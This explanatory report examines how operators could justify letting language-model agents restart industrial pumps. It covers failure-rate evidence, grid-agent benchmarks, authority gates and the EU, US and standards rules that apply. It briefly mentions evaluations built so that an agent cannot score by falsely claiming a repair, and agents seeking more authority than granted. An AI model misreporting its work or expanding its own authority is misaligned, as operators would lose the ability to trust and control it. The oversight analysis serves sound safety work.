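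Fault injection can fill this gap. Engineers might shut the valve 300 times under varied conditions, mostly in simulation. If the agent never tries to start the pump, the bound on its miss rate for this hazard falls to about 1 in 100. Shut valves account for about 1 in 200 stops in the records, so they should cause at most about 1 dangerous restart in 20,000. This is much more efficient than waiting for 30,000 ordinary restarts, most of which involve healthy pumps. Four hazards like this could still add up to 1 in 5,000, so the operator would need more trials or the protection circuit. The calculation also leaves out any hazard missing from the list.

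Shadow operation exposes the agent to real noise, stale readings and badly labelled sensors, but its decisions are hard to score. If the agent would have restarted a pump but the engineer inspected it first, the log doesn't show whether the restart would have worked.

Once the agent can act with a reviewer's approval, its commands affect the pumps, but the reviewer stops some of the bad ones. The operator should count dangerous proposals as well as dangerous restarts. The operator should also have someone else inspect a sample of the approved proposals, because an inattentive reviewer can make a poor agent look reliable.

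Limiting the agent to fewer pumps reduces the risk but slows the collection of evidence. If it controls only ten of the 500 pumps, it makes a restart every two or three days, and 300 restarts take about two years. With 100 pumps, they take 75 days. The operator could choose pumps in halls with plenty of spare cooling, so that a mistake does little harm while the record builds up.

### Results on simulated grids

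Much of the published evidence on language-model agents in power grids comes from simulation. So far, it does not support letting them act alone.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which tries to bring simulated grids back within their operating limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases (43.6%). Its success rate was 61.5% on a grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect) but only 23.1% on one with 57, partly because it ran out of permitted steps. Real transmission grids are far larger than either. The agent also cut total violations from 497 to 237. Such partial repairs could help an engineer who reviews them, but they aren't enough for an agent working alone.

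The evaluation counted violations by running the simulator again after the agent had finished, so an agent couldn't score by claiming a repair it hadn't made. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a test of grid studies, takes the same precaution with a hidden evaluator that recalculates the physics.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on grids so short of voltage support that the standard calculation of power flows had no solution. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch equipment that supports the voltage, and change transformer settings. Agents that could try an action in the simulator and see the result generally did better than chatbots that had to choose the whole sequence in advance. Splitting the work among several agents cost more without consistently improving results.

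RestoreBench is a useful test of problem-solving, but a limited test of autonomy. Each grid has only 46 cases, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail about 6% of the time. Mansutti and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, although a language model's answers vary between runs. They included only cases they knew could be solved in at most ten steps, so an agent never has to recognise that it can't solve a problem and should call an engineer. A case can also count as solved even if some voltages are outside the normal range.

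*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a checker instead of the agent. The checker simulates each command on a 14-bus grid before releasing it. A random generator, standing in for a language model, proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, and the checker blocked them all. The 95% interval for its failure rate was 0 to 0.76%.

Rafy used the checker's own model of the grid to decide which actions were unsafe, so, as he points out, the result shows only that the checker follows its own rules. When the lines could carry 20% less power than the checker assumed, it accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions. An operator should test any simulator in a safety case this way, by making the simulated plant differ from the checker's model and measuring how quickly the results get worse.

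### Right diagnosis, wrong action

An agent can identify a fault correctly and still do the wrong thing about it, and a diagnostic benchmark would give it full marks. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a framework that scores the proposed action separately. It was written for industrial plants, and its first step is to establish how much authority the agent has:

- **A0, advisory:** the agent can explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone, but can't order a change to the plant.
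- **A1, supervised:** it can propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** it can propose actions from a fixed set, within a fixed operating range.

An agent's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance if a sensor becomes unreliable, but the agent's own claim that it needs more authority is not grounds for expanding it.

Each proposal then has to pass five hard gates. The examples in the last column apply them to the campus pumps:

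| Gate | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the proposal complete and valid? | It doesn't name a pump |
| T1 | Is the evidence valid and current? | The pressure reading is an hour old |
| T2 | Does the proposal deal with the hazard that matters, or pass the decision to someone who can? | It ignores a leak alarm |
| T3 | Do the agent's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action? | An advisory agent orders a restart |
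| T4 | Are the predicted physical effects acceptable? | The restart would overload a breaker |

A proposal must pass all five gates to receive an overall score and a ranking for usefulness (T5). An ordinary average could hide a serious failure. Under ADMITBench's own weights, a proposal with zero for T3 and full marks for everything else would score 80%. A last level, T6, records the reasons.

In an example from Misra and colleagues, an agent might correctly identify that a chemical reactor has lost cooling, then recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. In their test case D03, an agent working on a distillation column should escalate because it lacks the authority to act. Similarly, a pump agent at level A0 should ask the operator to restart the pump. It would fail if it issued the restart command itself, though an agent at A2 could pass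 with the same command.

The framework also gives credit for caution. An agent that can't identify the fault may still pass by holding its position, asking for a check or calling someone. This creates a better incentive than a benchmark that rewards lucky guesses and gives no credit for handing the problem to a person.

ADMITBench is a draft white paper, published in August 2026 by staff at the company Refiant and at Imperial College London. It has profiles of only two plants, a reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. The test cases are public, so developers could tune an agent to them, and the white paper reports no results for any language model. The gates are also only as reliable as the plant rules they are based on. Misra and colleagues stress that passing is neither certification nor permission to deploy an agent. For now, an operator can use the idea of hard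 gates in a safety case but cannot cite an ADMITBench score as proof.

### When earlier evidence expires

Daniels and Tudor note that the statistics apply only to the version of the software that was tested, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use. After any change, the earlier data no longer count unless someone can justify keeping them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software.

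This is a serious problem for language-model agents, because suppliers replace their models often. If the operator adopts a new model every six months, each version makes only about 3,650 restarts on the campus. Even with a perfect record, the bound can't fall below about 1 in 1,200, so 1 in 10,000 can't be demonstrated directly at this pace. The 1 in 1,000 target for an agent with a protection circuit can be demonstrated, but it takes five of the six months. Unless evidence from fault injection shortens the trial, each version then has about a month to work unsupervised before it is replaced.

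The operator also has to know when the agent has changed. New instructions or tools can alter its behaviour as much as a new model can. If another company hosts the model, the contract should let the operator stay on a fixed version until its replacement has passed the tests.

Some evidence still applies after the operator replaces the agent's model. The records still show how often valves are shut, and tests of the protection circuit remain valid because the circuit hasn't changed. The operator can repeat the replay, simulation and fault-injection tests within weeks, then have the agent act only with approval for a while.

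A change to the plant can make an agent unsafe even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the old pump motors could safely restart after ten minutes, and contractors install new ones that need an hour to cool. The agent's record is still clean, but its limit of one restart every half hour is now dangerous. The operator has to update the limit, the simulator and the temperature switch before the agent restarts any of the new pumps.

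## What do laws and standards require?

In late 2026, few binding rules specifically cover agents that restart pumps unsupervised, but older rules about the equipment and the people near it still apply. Under the US lockout rule, for instance, a technician's lock keeps a pump off whether the start command comes from a colleague or from software. Most official documents on AI in industrial plants are only advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for critical infrastructure don't start until December 2027.

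### The December 2025 guidance

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published joint advice on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

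1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how it fails, train their staff to check its output, and keep up the skills needed to run the plant by hand.
2. **Consider whether the plant needs it.** An established technology may do the job with less risk. Operators should also control who sees their data and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** Everyone involved should know their responsibilities, and tests should start on equipment that isn't in production.
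4. **Build in oversight and fail-safes.** People should monitor the AI, and the plant should be able to run without it.

The agencies describe plants with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from sensors and actuators (level 0) up to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that restarts pumps would therefore act at much lower levels than the agencies consider typical.

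They state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false answers.

The agencies don't define a safety decision. Tripping a boiler clearly is one. Even a routine-looking pump restart involves one, because someone or something has to decide that no technician is working on the pump. A sensible reading is that the agent may request the restart, while the technician's lock and a wired protection circuit determine whether the pump can start. The warning seems to be aimed mainly at language models, since the agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small predictive models in local controllers.

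CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. That advice is hard to follow when the process safety time is 150 seconds, as in the invented server hall, so conventional automation would have to handle that fault.

Each process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for reverting, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

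The agencies prefer that the plant push its readings out to a buffer, where the AI can read them without a permanent connection into the plant. This suits an agent that only advises, but an agent that acts also needs a way to send commands back. One solution is to run the program that checks the agent's requests inside the plant and have it fetch those requests from outside.

The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify in numbers how reliable an agent should be or how many tests are enough. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for office-style IT, so an operator can't simply take the numbers from those standards.

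### When is an agent a safety component?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI. One list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Whether the requirements apply to an agent in one of these fields depends mostly on whether it counts as a safety component.

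The EU rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

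The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, explain which AI systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft limits "safety component" in this field to AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. The organisation using the AI must also be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive. The same agent can therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

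The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Handling trouble tickets, optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Sensing pressure in a water monitoring system | Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Detecting anomalies that affect grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting electricity demand, where other systems handle safety |
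| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic without directly changing anything |

By these examples, agents like those in Microsoft's Azure network would probably fall outside the high-risk category, even though they change live equipment. An agent that restarts pumps behind an independent protection circuit might too. This gives operators a good reason to install independent protection, but it also exempts some powerful agents from the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

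The law may apply more widely than the draft guidelines. For example, an agent that optimises a telephone network could bring the network down and leave people unable to call an ambulance. No equipment would be damaged, so the agent doesn't protect the infrastructure physically. But its failure would endanger people's health, which is enough under the law's July text. Courts follow the law rather than the guidelines, so a supplier who relies only on the draft is taking a risk.

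### What the high-risk duties demand

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 17 of the AI Act require the provider to:

- identify risks and reduce them throughout the system's life;
- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- manage the quality of the training data;
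- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely;
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but doesn't require a separate protection layer or set a maximum failure rate.

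For most of these systems, the provider also judges its own compliance. Outside assessment under Annex III currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council's July law. A provider could therefore choose a weak threshold for its pump agent, test the agent against it and declare that the agent passes, though an authority can challenge this later.

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines these as including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A 13-hour outage that ends with service fully restored may not count as irreversible, so some instructive failures could go unreported.

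These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The July law moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI that is part of certain regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Repair robots count as machinery, and the Commission must add similar AI requirements to the separate machinery rules by that same date.

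Until then, the Act requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Agents already in use may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. If a supplier sells the first unit of a pump agent in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units in 2029 without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant design change. It should, because the operator's old test results may no longer apply.

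### Grids, reactors and water

Sector regulators mostly control who may run equipment and how it must be protected. Their older rules rarely mention AI, but many still apply to agents.

NERC's reliability standards for the US grid become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. PER-003-2, in force since 2019, requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. An agent can't hold the certificate, so it can't replace the person at the desk. The standard doesn't forbid automatic action, and breakers and generator controls have acted automatically for decades.

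The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stricter rules for existing power reactors. Title 10, Part 50 of the federal regulations has long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. It also requires the protection system to be separate enough from the control system to keep working if the control system fails. A plant needs the NRC's prior approval for changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. Although these rules don't mention AI, they would keep most agents away from the controls.

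In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC described a range of uses, from tools that inform people to fully autonomous operation, and expected greater autonomy to need more regulatory scrutiny. The plan prepares staff for proposals to use AI in these ways but doesn't approve any of the uses. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so an operator should check the current text of Part 50.

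US water companies have less specific duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems, and to prepare emergency plans. An agent that controls pumps belongs in that assessment, but the law sets no test for the agent. New York's reporting order of September 2026 will help regulators learn where agents are used, but it doesn't limit what they may do.

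### Machine learning in safety standards

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Its 2010 edition, which predates modern language models, includes a table of software techniques that lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Developers can still use the technique if they justify doing so. The entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults, so it doesn't settle whether a neural network may be used for other tasks, such as detecting dangerous pressure.

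The standard's general method is a bigger obstacle to using a learned model. Engineers write down exactly what the software should do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, and test the result. A learned model has no line of code that corresponds to "stop the pump if the outlet valve is shut". Its behaviour is spread over many learned weights, and a small change in the input may change its output.

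ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses three ways to combine AI with safety functions. For a pump, they would look like this:

- **AI inside the safety function:** a neural network decides when to stop the pump in an emergency.
- **Conventional protection around AI:** an agent runs the pump, and a wired circuit stops it in dangerous conditions.
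- **AI as a design tool:** a language model helps engineers write the emergency logic, which they then verify.

Conventional protection around the AI is the easiest of these to justify today, because engineers can apply established methods to the circuit.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can compensate with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A large language model that makes safety decisions would presumably belong in Class III for now.

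TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor is the TS 22440 series, and Part 1 will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a companion to existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who advertises compliance with a draft is therefore promising to meet a text that could still change.

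### How the rules compare

| | CISA's guidance | EU high-risk duties | IEC 61508 | US reactor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Voluntary unless something else requires it | Binding, under revision |
| Scope | AI in operational technology | AI safety components at critical entities | Electronic and software-based safety functions | Licensed reactors |
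| Human oversight | People involved in critical decisions | People able to override and stop the AI | Depends on the safety function | Licensed operators at the controls |
| Independent protection | Fallback to conventional or manual control | Optional way to make the AI robust | Usual way to protect against a faulty controller | Separate protection system |
| Proof before use | Staged tests, no target | Tests against the provider's own thresholds | Failure-rate targets and controlled development | NRC approval for riskier changes |

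An operator who meets the requirements in one column doesn't necessarily meet those in the others. For example, having a person approve every restart satisfies much of CISA's advice on oversight but doesn't lower the failure rate of a pressure switch. For a dangerous plant, the safety standards and reactor rules are the better model because they address what happens when the controller is wrong. The AI Act covers training data, documentation and suppliers more fully.

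### Advice that people always follow

If an agent recommends 1,000 switching operations on a grid and the operator accepts 998 of them within seconds, the agent is officially advisory but effectively runs the grid, with a short delay for approval.

The EU's rules address part of this problem. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, in the Commission's view, a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because the classification depends only on its intended purpose. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by adding an "approve" button. But the draft doesn't class traffic software as high-risk if it provides insights without directly changing anything, even if staff follow every suggestion. The NERC certificate doesn't fill this gap, because it shows that operators are competent but not whether they checked the agent's advice.

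A high acceptance rate could also mean that the advice is good. A regulator could require operators to test their staff with fake requests and report the results. If the staff catch very few, the agent should meet the standards for agents that act alone.

### An agent in someone else's cloud

A sector regulator can inspect a water plant, but the agent that advises the plant may run in another country. If the company hosting the model changes it, the plant's own equipment and configuration stay the same, so an inspector could easily miss the change.

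The AI Act applies to suppliers outside the EU if their AI's output is used in the EU. The draft guidelines may still leave a gap, because they require the deployer to be a critical entity. For example, a designated water company might hire a contractor to run its pumps with a cloud agent. If the contractor counts as the deployer and has no designation of its own, the agent could fall outside the category even though the danger is the same. The Commission should close this gap in the final version.

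CISA and its partners advise operators to use contracts to specify security duties, incident response and rights to audit, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find that their AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. These terms are useful, but a small water company may have little power to negotiate them with a large cloud company.

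### Operator, integrator and model supplier

One company might supply a pump agent's language model, while a second, the integrator, supplies the tools and sells the finished agent to the operator. If the agent starts a pump with a shut valve, each of the three can blame another, because the operator chose to use the agent, the integrator connected the tools, and the model supplier trained the model that chose the command.

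For a high-risk agent, the AI Act assigns the roles roughly as follows:

| Organisation | Usual role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Supplier to the provider | Agree in writing what information, access and help the integrator will get |
| Integrator | Provider | Make sure the whole agent meets the high-risk duties |
| Operator | Deployer | Use it as instructed, oversee it and monitor it |

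An operator that uses a tool sold for saving energy to prevent burst pipes may become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The July law then requires the original provider to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless that provider clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An operator should check for such a clause before building on a general-purpose product.

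A provider may also not know that its product is high-risk, because critical entities don't have to tell suppliers that they have been designated as critical. McCann FitzGerald notes that they can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

These rules allocate regulatory duties, but contracts and liability law determine who pays for a flooded hall. The contract should also settle who approves a new model version, who keeps the logs, and who investigates a dangerous command. CISA and its partners recommend that the operator control the conditions under which AI features can be switched off. The operator should insist on that control for equipment that can hurt people, because it may have to disconnect the agent long before the three companies agree on what went wrong.
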